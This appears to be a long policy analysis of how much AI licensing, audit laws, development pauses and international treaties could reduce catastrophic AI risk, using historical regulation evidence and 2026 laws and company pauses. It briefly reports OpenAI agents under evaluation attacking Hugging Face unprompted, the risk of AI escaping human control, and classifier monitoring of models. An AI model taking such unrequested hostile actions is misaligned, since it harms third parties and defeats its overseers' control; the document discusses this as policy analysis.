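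The Boeing 737 MAX is a better-known case of failed detection. American regulators certified the airliner in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Regulators then grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed the software. This correction worked well, but it came only after the crashes had revealed the fault. If an AI catastrophe ended human control, nobody could make such a correction afterwards.

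### Licences for new drivers

Car crashes are common enough for researchers to measure the outcome of licensing by counting deaths. One example is graduated driver licensing, though it licenses people rather than machines. Young people must first drive under supervision, then alone with limits on night driving or carrying young passengers, before they get a full licence.

Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling reviewed 34 studies in *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*. Among 16-year-olds, crashes per head of population fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year (range 8% to 27%), and crashes causing injury by 21% (range 2% to 46%). The studies differed too much to combine into a single estimate, and the reviewers could not tell which restrictions had helped most.

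In *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes* (2011), Masten, Foss and Marshall studied fatal crashes across the United States from 1986 to 2007. They compared states that restricted both night driving and passengers with states that had neither restriction.

| Age of driver | Change in fatal crashes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −26% | −35% to −16% |
| 17 | −9% | −17% to +1% |
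| 18 | +12% | +1% to +23% |
| 19 | +5% | −2% to +13% |
| 16 to 19 together | −3% | −8% to +3% |

The efficacy for all teenage drivers was 3%, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, but a legislator who saw only the result for 16-year-olds would put it at 26%. The researchers did not establish why 18-year-olds had more fatal crashes. The restrictions may have left them with less experience, or some teenagers may have put off getting a licence until the restrictions no longer applied to them.

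An AI licence could seem more effective than it is for a similar reason. If it made the most capable developers safer while other developers or later systems became more dangerous, a study of the licensed systems in their first years would not detect the added danger.

### Inspections and changes of ownership

Studies of inspection are often easier to interpret than studies of licensing, because an agency can choose at random which workplaces to inspect. But inspectors arrive after a business has opened, so these studies provide little evidence about the effect of refusing it permission to open. They can help estimate how much harm inspectors prevent by looking for hazards and ordering repairs.

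*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state chose at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, with a confidence interval from 2.1% to 17.7%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%, which may mean that inspections prevented the more serious injuries in particular, though the confidence interval is wide, from about 8% to 51%.

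The same researchers later studied a federal programme that sent inspectors to some of the most hazardous workplaces in the country. The sample was much larger, at 13,251 workplaces, and the programme chose among them by lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over the inspection year and the next three years. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, and the estimated reduction at those they inspected was 4%. The result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. It also slightly understates the effect of inspections, because inspectors later visited 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery.

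Some evidence points to a larger effect. In *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, Li and Singleton (2019) compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that the federal programme used as a cutoff for selecting workplaces. The two groups should be similar, except that those above the cutoff are more likely to be inspected. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and Singleton estimated that inspections led to 1.6 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, counting only injuries that resulted in time off, restricted duties or a transfer. This estimate applies to workplaces near the cutoff, and the average effect across all workplaces may differ.

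In the licensing formula's terms, these studies measure the combined effect of detection and correction, plus any extra care employers take because they expect a visit. The starting example assumed that detection and correction would remove 20% of the risk from licensed developers (40% × 50%). If an AI licence removed only as much as the randomised inspections did, 4% to 9.4%, and covered 70% of the risk, its efficacy would be about 3% to 7%. The comparison is loose. A licence review may find more because it can take years, while an inspection takes days, but reviewers may be less able to recognise a dangerous AI system than workplace inspectors are to recognise a dangerous machine.

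Research on reactor ownership bears even less directly on licensing, though it uses some of the same nuclear safety data. About half of American commercial reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent power companies when states restructured their electricity markets. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that were sold with those that were not and found that safety improved after the sales. Her measure of unsafe events combined unplanned events that could lead to an accident, fires, and serious enforcement actions by the regulator. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, revisited research that used emergency shutdowns to measure the effect of restructuring. After they corrected problems in the methods and data, the effect of the sales was much smaller and less statistically significant. Neither study can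 support a claim about licences, and the disagreement shows that estimates of nuclear safety are sensitive to how the data are handled.

### Why rare accidents defeat measurement

None of these studies included a catastrophe, or was likely to. Suppose a licence cuts the accident rate by 14%, and researchers follow equal numbers of licensed and unlicensed firms of the same size. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, they would need to observe about 740 accidents among the unlicensed firms and 640 among the licensed ones. If the licence halved the rate, about 70 accidents in total would be enough. The world has had only a handful of reactor accidents as serious as Three Mile Island in 1979.

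Britain's safety rules for offshore oil may well have worked, but the accident record is weak evidence that they did. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then began to require a safety case, a document in which the operator identifies an installation's major hazards and explains how it controls them. The regulator must accept the safety case before the installation can operate, which makes it close to a licence. No accident of that size has happened on a British platform since. But if such disasters would otherwise happen once every 25 years on average, there was about a 30% chance of having none in 30 years even if the safety case had no effect.

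More data would not solve the problem of finding a fair comparison. Governments usually license a whole industry at once, leaving no unlicensed firms as a control group. Where some reviews are stricter than others, the reasons, such as a plant's complexity or local opposition, tend to affect safety too. Comparing the years before and after a rule is also unreliable. If a rule for American reactors had taken effect in 1984 and had no effect on safety, comparing that year with 2020 would still have made the rule appear to have caused the 97% fall in reports.

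Researchers therefore use small, frequent accidents as a surrogate measure, which may not track the rate of catastrophes. A regulator can reduce minor failures by requiring better maintenance and clearer procedures, but a meltdown usually takes several failures together, perhaps in a combination that no one has planned for. If the measures that prevent minor failures also prevent some of the failures in that chain, disasters will become rarer too, though not necessarily by 42%. Minor incidents may be an even weaker guide to catastrophic risk for AI. A developer could eliminate data leaks and abusive chatbots, the kinds of incidents regulators usually record, without learning whether its next system would try to escape human control.

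### What the AI laws of 2025 and 2026 require

Governments have passed several laws on frontier AI, but none of the main ones makes a developer obtain approval before it releases a model.

| Law | Main requirements | Prior approval of AI models? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act, enacted December 2025 | Similar to California's | No |
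| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit from January 2028 | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed September 2026 | AI auditors register with the state, and can seek an optional credential | No |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce serious risks | No, but the EU can restrict or recall a model |

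California's SB 53 applies most heavily to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

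Illinois goes furthest of the three states by requiring an independent audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond the other states' laws, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in either of them. The auditor must be independent of the developer and have expertise in the safety of frontier models. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the audit must assess the developer's internal controls and whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, but a bad audit does not automatically keep a model off the market.

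The closest thing to a licence in any of the state laws is California's registration requirement for AI auditors. From 2029, nobody in the state may sell certain AI audits without registering, and auditors must not have financial or other interests that could impair their objectivity, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Developers do not need an audit to do business in the state, though having one may reduce their legal liability if their systems cause harm. On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing accredited auditors inside frontier AI companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch". Either could improve detection or correction more than registering auditors does.

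The European Union has stronger corrective powers than the American states. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026, but they apply mostly after a developer has put a model on the market, and they depend on the Commission finding out that the model is dangerous.

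### Where the laws would lose efficacy

Coverage depends on how lawmakers define the regulated models. The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that only a handful of models exceed this threshold so far, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The EU's threshold for its stricter rules is ten times lower. The state laws also apply to developers elsewhere if people in those states can use their models. These rules cover the largest systems well, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, a growing share of the risk will come from models below the threshold.

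The Illinois audit is weaker on detection than a licence review would be, because the auditor mainly checks whether a company follows the law and its own framework. Nuclear staff, by contrast, examined the reactor's design and asked for changes. A company whose framework requires too few tests could follow it perfectly and release a dangerous model. The audit should still catch a company that skips tests it promised to run, which matters because developers have kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

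Correction relies on publicity and fines. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are at most 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and negligible for the largest developers. A damaging report could cost a developer far more in lost customers or lawsuits. Even so, an efficacy of 3.5%, from the first table's row with 10% detection, seems a better starting guess for an audit law than the 14% example, though nobody has evidence on whether 3.5% is too high or too low.

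Evidence is lacking partly because the laws are new. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away. It will also be hard to separate what the laws have changed from what developers would have done anyway. OpenAI, for instance, endorsed the Illinois bill and, on the day the Illinois House passed it, published a governance framework designed to fit all three state laws.

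Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, see SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies check the claims. They expect AI incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as systems improve, so the number of incidents could rise even if the law prevented some of them. In the nuclear case, by contrast, reports were falling anyway. The new duty to report will also add incidents that companies previously kept private. There are too few frontier developers on either side of the law's $500 million revenue cutoff to make the kind of comparison that Li and Singleton made with injury rates.

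Detection is the share that regulators could measure soonest. They could give auditors a set of models, some deliberately trained to behave dangerously, and count how many of those the auditors found. A 40% success rate would not prove that auditors would catch 40% of real dangers, since a planted fault may be easier to find than an unintended one. But if auditors found only 10% of the planted faults, a legislature would have good reason not to assume 40% when deciding whether a licensing law is worth its cost.

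## Whether a pause removes risk or postpones it

Refusing a licence stops one system because it looks unsafe, whereas a pause stops all more capable systems for a time, safe or not. When the pause ends, developers take the step they would otherwise have taken earlier. If nothing else has changed by then, the pause has only postponed the danger. Its efficacy depends on what people do with the time and on what goes wrong while they wait.

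### Transition risk and state risk

Transition risk comes from taking a particular step, such as building the first superhuman AI. Humanity faces it once, and waiting lowers it only if someone makes the step safer in the meantime. State risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. While countries hold large nuclear arsenals, for example, there is some chance of nuclear war every year, and the risk over twenty years is roughly twice the risk over ten.

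The distinction comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering bypass surgery. The operation might kill him at once, but without it he has a small chance of dying every day, and those chances add up. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon makes sense only if surgery improves faster than his heart fails.

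State risk counts against a pause only if superhuman AI would reduce it. Bostrom thinks AI could do so by helping to avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. If AI would not change the chance of nuclear war, the world faces that risk with or without a pause, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

### A model of a pause

Let r be the transition risk if developers go ahead now, b the state risk per year, and T the length of the pause in years. Suppose safety work halves the transition risk every h years, so that r × 2^(−T/h) remains when the pause ends. Humanity has to survive each year of the pause and then the transition, so the total risk is

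1 − (1 − b)^T × (1 − r × 2^(−T/h)).

If the transition risk is 10%, the state risk is 0.2% a year, and safety work halves the transition risk every ten years, humanity has a 99.6% chance of surviving a two-year pause, and the transition risk falls to 8.7%. The total risk is about 9.1%, compared with 10% without a pause, so the pause has an efficacy of about 9%. If safety work achieves nothing, the total risk is about 10.4% and the efficacy is −4%. The total includes catastrophes unrelated to AI, because a pause that exposed humanity to more of those would not help.

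| Safety work halves the transition risk every | Total risk, 2-year pause | Efficacy | Total risk, 10-year pause | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5.4% | 46% | 2.3% | 77% |
| 10 years | 9.1% | 9% | 6.9% | 31% |
| 50 years | 10.1% | −1% | 10.5% | −5% |
| Never | 10.4% | −4% | 11.8% | −18% |

These inputs are illustrative. Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, or about 0.035% a year combined. Existential catastrophe is a stricter standard than five billion deaths. The state risk of 0.2% is nearly six times as high as Ord's combined figure, which allows for harm from AI systems already in use.

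A pause can last too long. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to stop waiting is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. In the example where transition risk halves every ten years, that happens after about 18 years, when transition risk has fallen to 2.8% and total risk reaches its minimum of 6.3%. Each further year adds more state risk than the transition risk it removes. A pause longer than about 51 years would leave humanity worse off than no pause.

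The efficacy of a pause also depends on the size of the transition risk. If that risk is only 1%, the same two-year pause raises the total risk to about 1.3%, because there is little transition risk to remove and the state risk is as large as before. Even a free pause would increase total risk if the transition risk were below about 3%. For a pause costing $5 trillion, with stakes of $3.3 quadrillion, the break-even point is about 4.1%. The earlier calculation for a $5 trillion pause assumed a fixed 10% efficacy and gave a break-even point of 1.5%, which would be much too low here.

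### Safety research without newer models

During a pause, researchers can study only existing systems, so the halving time depends on how much they can learn from those systems. *The Checklist*, an older essay on what success in AI safety would require, argues that safety work depends in large part on access to frontier technology. If so, a pause in development would also slow that work.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still applies this argument to 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, likens studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models, by contrast, show in practice what can go wrong, and that an extra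 year or two of alignment work on them could "greatly reduce" the risk. He gives no figure, but if he means that two years would halve the transition risk, the efficacy in the table is 46%.

Researchers would have plenty to do in those two years. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a list that includes better methods for seeing inside models, stronger mechanisms for controlling them, practice for outside auditors and the automation of alignment research. Anthropic's August study of automated researchers supports part of this, since its agents worked on existing models. But some of the harder failures that Anthropic's researchers expect only in long tasks may not appear in current models.

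As a compromise, Bostrom proposes reaching the first fully capable system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he finds is the best plan under many of his assumptions. He assumes that safety research makes moderate progress before that system exists, very rapid progress for weeks or months once researchers can test it, and slower but still fast progress for about another year, after which returns diminish. In the model above, a two-year pause would have an efficacy of 9% if it came early, with a halving time of ten years, and 46% if it came late, with a halving time of two.

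The case for pausing late assumes that developers can safely keep a dangerous system in their laboratories. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. If holding such systems raised the state risk to about 2.7% a year, it would cancel the whole benefit of the late pause. Bostrom accepts that near-superhuman systems may make the world more dangerous, and considers this a reason to keep the pause short.

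### Whether institutions would use the time

A pause can also make the transition safer if governments use it to prepare. Illinois will not require independent audits of frontier developers until January 2028, so a system that would otherwise arrive in 2027 would be covered only if a two-year pause delayed it. Suppose the pause allowed a licensing law with an efficacy of 14% to take effect before the transition. The transition risk would fall from 8.7% to 7.5%, and the total risk to 7.9%. The efficacy of the pause would more than double, to about 21%.

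A pause deserves credit for a law passed while it is in force only if the law would otherwise have come too late. Governments often act when danger seems near, and a pause may remove that pressure. Bostrom warns that a pause could backfire by bringing in rules that add paperwork without reducing the real risks, or by exempting national security, which would move AI work into secretive military programmes. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. A pause meant to be short could also become a permanent ban, enforced by a strong surveillance apparatus.

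Bostrom does not estimate how likely these possibilities are. He also gives reasons for hope, including that a campaign for a pause could increase funding for safety work even if it failed. The case for institutional progress also lacks numerical estimates. Amodei plausibly argues that society needs more time for public deliberation, but the value of that time depends on what the public and its representatives decide.

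### Overhang

During a pause, chips may keep getting cheaper and researchers may keep finding more efficient ways to train models. These unused improvements form an overhang, which developers can exploit as soon as the pause ends. At its mildest, an overhang lets them make up lost time. If they make up half of it, a two-year pause delays the transition by only one year, and its efficacy in the main example falls from 9% to 5%.

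An abrupt restart could also make the transition more dangerous. Bostrom worries about explosive advances in a world that has missed the chance to learn from weaker systems. If the restart raised the transition risk from 8.7% to just 9.6%, it would cancel the benefit of the two-year pause.

Other technologies are an uncertain guide to whether pausing AI would create such an overhang. A reader of the AI Impacts blog expected many of them to have none, because their progress depends on research into the technology itself. AI progress may depend more on computing power, which would get cheaper even if companies stopped training frontier models. If AI progress is limited by research instead, or if a pause also stops the supply of chips, the overhang should be smaller.

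A pause that begins late also gives governments less warning if somebody breaks it. *AI breakout time* argues that existing models already speed up the development of their successors, so moving from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous capabilities takes less time than moving from 60% to 80%. The shorter warning counts against Bostrom's advice to hurry to the threshold and stop there.

Better algorithms can also make a pause impossible to enforce. *Is a pause enforceable* suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, at which training runs become too small to detect. Suppose training a frontier model takes 100,000 chips today. If algorithms halve that number every year, training would take about 100 chips after ten years. If they halve it every four years, training would still take nearly 18,000 chips after ten years.

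### What delay means for people now alive

Postponing a catastrophe has some value even if it removes no risk. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If everyone dies two years later, they get back two of those years, or 5% of the loss. At a 10% risk, and counting only American lives, that is worth about $16.5 trillion. The delay is equivalent to an efficacy of 5%, slightly more than the 4% that the two-year pause loses to state risk when safety work achieves nothing.

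Against this, people may die waiting for what advanced AI could have given them. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom makes the argument with numbers. He supposes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could restore everyone to the health of a 20-year-old, with a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it immediately then increases the average person's expected lifespan, compared with never building it, if

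(1 − risk of universal death) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds at any risk below about 97%. If AI would add only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the limit drops to 33%.

The 97% figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and a pause is a third option. The two-year pause in the main example lowers the total risk by 0.93 percentage points, which saves about 77 million lives on average in a population of 8.3 billion. But about 170,000 people die every day, or 124 million in two years. If superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths whenever the transition went well, which is 90% of the time, the pause loses about 112 million lives on average, more than it saves among people now alive. It saves more than it loses if AI would prevent fewer than about 70% of those deaths. A long wait for clinical trials would not change this comparison much, because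 the pause would push back the whole schedule by two years.

The count gives every death equal weight. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old or ill, while extinction would kill children too. Without a cure for ageing, the average death a pause prevents would therefore take away many more years of life than the average death it allows. If ageing could be reversed, an 80-year-old would have as much to gain as anyone. Bostrom notes that old and sick people have reason to want superintelligence sooner than young and healthy people do.

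The optimal delays in Bostrom's timing models are usually under ten years, but the models seem to overstate how many people would die during a short delay. They assume everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years of life. In reality, about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, because most people are not yet old. With the lower rate, the optimal delays should be longer.

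He also deliberately counts only people now alive. Counting future generations makes the loss from extinction far larger but barely changes the loss from a short delay, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays could then be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. The list thezvi quotes comes with a similar judgement, that the benefits are secondary when the risk is high because few things would do more than delay them.

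### The proposals of 2026

The longest proposed delays depend on an agreement between the United States and China. *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, is a scenario published in July by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Semafor, the plan stops frontier development for only a couple of years. The rest of the ten-year delay therefore has to come from slower progress under negotiated limits.

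If AI systems kept improving somewhat during a delay, researchers would have better systems to study, which could help safety research. Less would also be lost by waiting. Semafor points out that current capabilities could support years of innovation and growth if companies built enough data centres, and a reader of the plan quotes a footnote in which average real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s. That figure comes from the group's own economic model, but even a much smaller gain would weaken the claim that a delay means giving up the benefits of AI.

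In October more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", an approximately ten-year halt to training new frontier models. Factories would switch from chips that can train such models to inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that governments could enforce the pause because the supply chain is concentrated. One Dutch company makes all the most advanced machines for printing chips, and one German company makes the mirrors those machines need. Until the new chips were ready, inspectors would register existing chips and check that nobody was using them for training.

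Under the design, which Fithian, Holliday and a co-author describe in Mint, governments would deal with the hardware overhang by phasing out the old training chips so that they could not fuel a new race. They claim the pause could last "a decade or more", depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Cheating would be easy to spot at first because training a frontier model takes so many chips. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model.

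Ten years without new frontier models would severely test whether safety research can progress on old ones. The proposal does allow internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips for declared work and might build the test systems that safety research needs. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part, though it could change within months if AI caused enough disruption. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also says that political will could change dramatically. Older treaties offer some evidence on whether countries would keep such an agreement for a decade.

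Amodei's September plan is much less demanding. He wants companies to keep training but improve capabilities more slowly, to gain the "extra year or two". Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to employees'. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He also supports chip restrictions on China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If safety work halves the transition risk every ten years, a delay of one to two years has an efficacy of about 5% to 9%.

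Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great and that AI can be built safely. His proposed legislation includes a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. In reply, thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. The objection about authoritarian states would then no longer apply, and the remaining disagreement would be about how large the transition risk is and how fast safety work can lower it.

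A domestic pause would be quicker to arrange. The first of four options in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce it would be to make companies spend all their computing power on running models for outside customers. Taken literally, that would leave them no computing power for their own safety experiments, a serious defect in a measure meant to allow more time for safety work. The AI Futures Project describes the option as a stopgap.

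### What the companies did with their pauses

In the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, and later said it restarted that run on August 28. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that engineers used the time to isolate untrusted code more strongly, tighten network restrictions and test the security of research environments. The company also extended its monitoring, in which automated classifiers inspect models' activity and alert staff to possible violations. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical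 security boundary is false. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

Most of this work makes it safer to keep powerful models inside a company. In the risk model, that mainly lowers the state risk, b, and perhaps also the danger of pausing late. OpenAI also ran smaller training experiments to collect evidence of alignment before going further, but it is hard to know how much two weeks of these experiments reduced the transition risk.

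Anthropic said in a post at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step but that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. He wanted predictable pacing across all the leading companies that outsiders could verify.

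On November 30 Amodei announced a longer delay, postponing the start of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number of fixes is a surrogate measure, since it does not account for how serious the issues were or how many remain.

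Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, and said that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. Anthropic is waiting because development has sped up. The evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If capabilities advance twice as fast and safety research does not, there is half as much time for safety work between model generations.

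If safety work halved the transition risk every ten years, a six-week pause by every developer would have an efficacy of about 0.6%. With a 10% transition risk, and counting only American lives, that reduction is worth about $1.9 trillion, probably far more than the pause would cost. A pause by one company is worth less. If its rivals keep training, the pause postpones the transition only if that company would have got there first, and by no more than its lead over the next company.

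## How often moratoria and restriction agreements have worked

A pause delivers its full benefit only if everyone complies for its whole duration. Past agreements by governments and scientists to restrict dangerous technologies give a rough idea of how often such agreements hold.

Whether a moratorium or restriction agreement has worked depends on the test: whether the people or countries that mattered adopted it, whether they obeyed it, whether it lasted as long as its makers intended, or whether it reduced the harm that prompted it. An agreement can have many members and restrain nobody. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has dozens of members, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. Rethink Priorities' *Will the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons affect nuclear deproliferation* counted 40 countries whose conduct would breach the treaty, and gave a very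 pessimistic assessment of whether any of them would ratify it.

### Eight restrictions

The scores below are judgements, and historians would dispute some of them.

| Restriction | Adopted? | Obeyed? | Lasted as planned? | Lowered harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Yes | Apparently | Yes | Probably little |
| Limits on human germline editing | Partly, with no global moratorium | Mostly, with a breach in 2018 | No end date | Unclear |
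| US gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17 | Yes, for federal money | Apparently | Yes | Unknown |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Yes, by three powers | Almost entirely | No | Only briefly |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | By nearly every country | Mostly | Yes | Probably |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | No, the Soviet Union cheated | Yes | Unclear |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Mostly, but not by Syria | Yes | Probably |
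| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

Scientists have complied well with short research pauses. In July 1974, leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Laboratories seem to have complied, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety guidelines. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the conference with keeping research from outpacing understanding of the risks. But the feared hazards never appeared, and the US government soon relaxed its rules, so the moratorium may have prevented very little.

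In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had a new review process. The pause could not stop laboratories that other funders supported, and nobody knows whether it prevented an accident.

Germline editing changes DNA that a child will pass on. Many countries forbid its use to start a pregnancy, and in 2015 the organisers of an international summit said such use would be irresponsible until it was safe and had broad public support. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The norm may still have deterred others.

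The nuclear test moratorium was somewhat like a pause between AI rivals. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban, apart from two Soviet tests in the first days. They did so without a treaty or inspections. The halt lasted 34 months, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The following month it exploded the largest bomb in history. Countries carried out about 178 tests in 1962, compared with about 116 in 1958. A halt of 34 months would be long enough for a two-year pause in AI development but would cover less than a third of a ten-year one.

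Treaties on weapons of mass destruction have lasted much longer, but some members have cheated. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) examines breaches of five security agreements. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed it, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to detect the programme. Iran belonged to a treaty with inspections, but an opposition group, not inspectors, revealed its secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors have had more success with declared chemical weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed more than 70,000 tonnes of them, although Syria used chemical weapons while it was a member.

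Agreements can also end for reasons that have little to do with cheating. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, because of Western support for Ukraine. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, President Trump later declined a Russian proposal to respect the treaty's central limits for one more year.

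Of the eight, only the Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer clearly passes every test. It has phased out 98% of those substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. Companies found substitutes for most uses, which made compliance inexpensive. Scientists can also detect violations by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas. Researchers later traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

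### What the statistical studies found

Case studies cannot show what would have happened without an agreement. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues made the broadest attempt to estimate this with numbers in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). They searched about 24,000 records for quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries and found 224, of which only 82 reported enough detail to combine. Those 82 studies covered 53 treaties, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. *Lessons for COP30* describes the research as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly the number of treaties in existence.

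Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime issues showed no significant effect in the intended direction. In these fields, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups did better, and effects were larger soon after signing than later.

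The result is discouraging for an AI treaty, but it does not mean that security treaties have zero efficacy. Hoffman and colleagues converted each result to a Z-statistic, its distance from zero in units of statistical uncertainty. This measures the strength of the evidence for an effect and cannot be used as the efficacy percentage in the break-even formula. A treaty between only the United States and China would fall outside the sample, although the better results in small groups are mildly encouraging for such a treaty.

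The studies' findings on monitoring differ from the views of arms control specialists. Wasil and colleagues consider verification essential, while Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that oversight and transparency mechanisms were not associated with better results. The two positions may be compatible. Oversight in a human rights treaty often consists of governments reporting on themselves, and an inspector's discovery changes little unless somebody acts on it. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but cannot impose sanctions, and can only refer a case to the UN Security Council.

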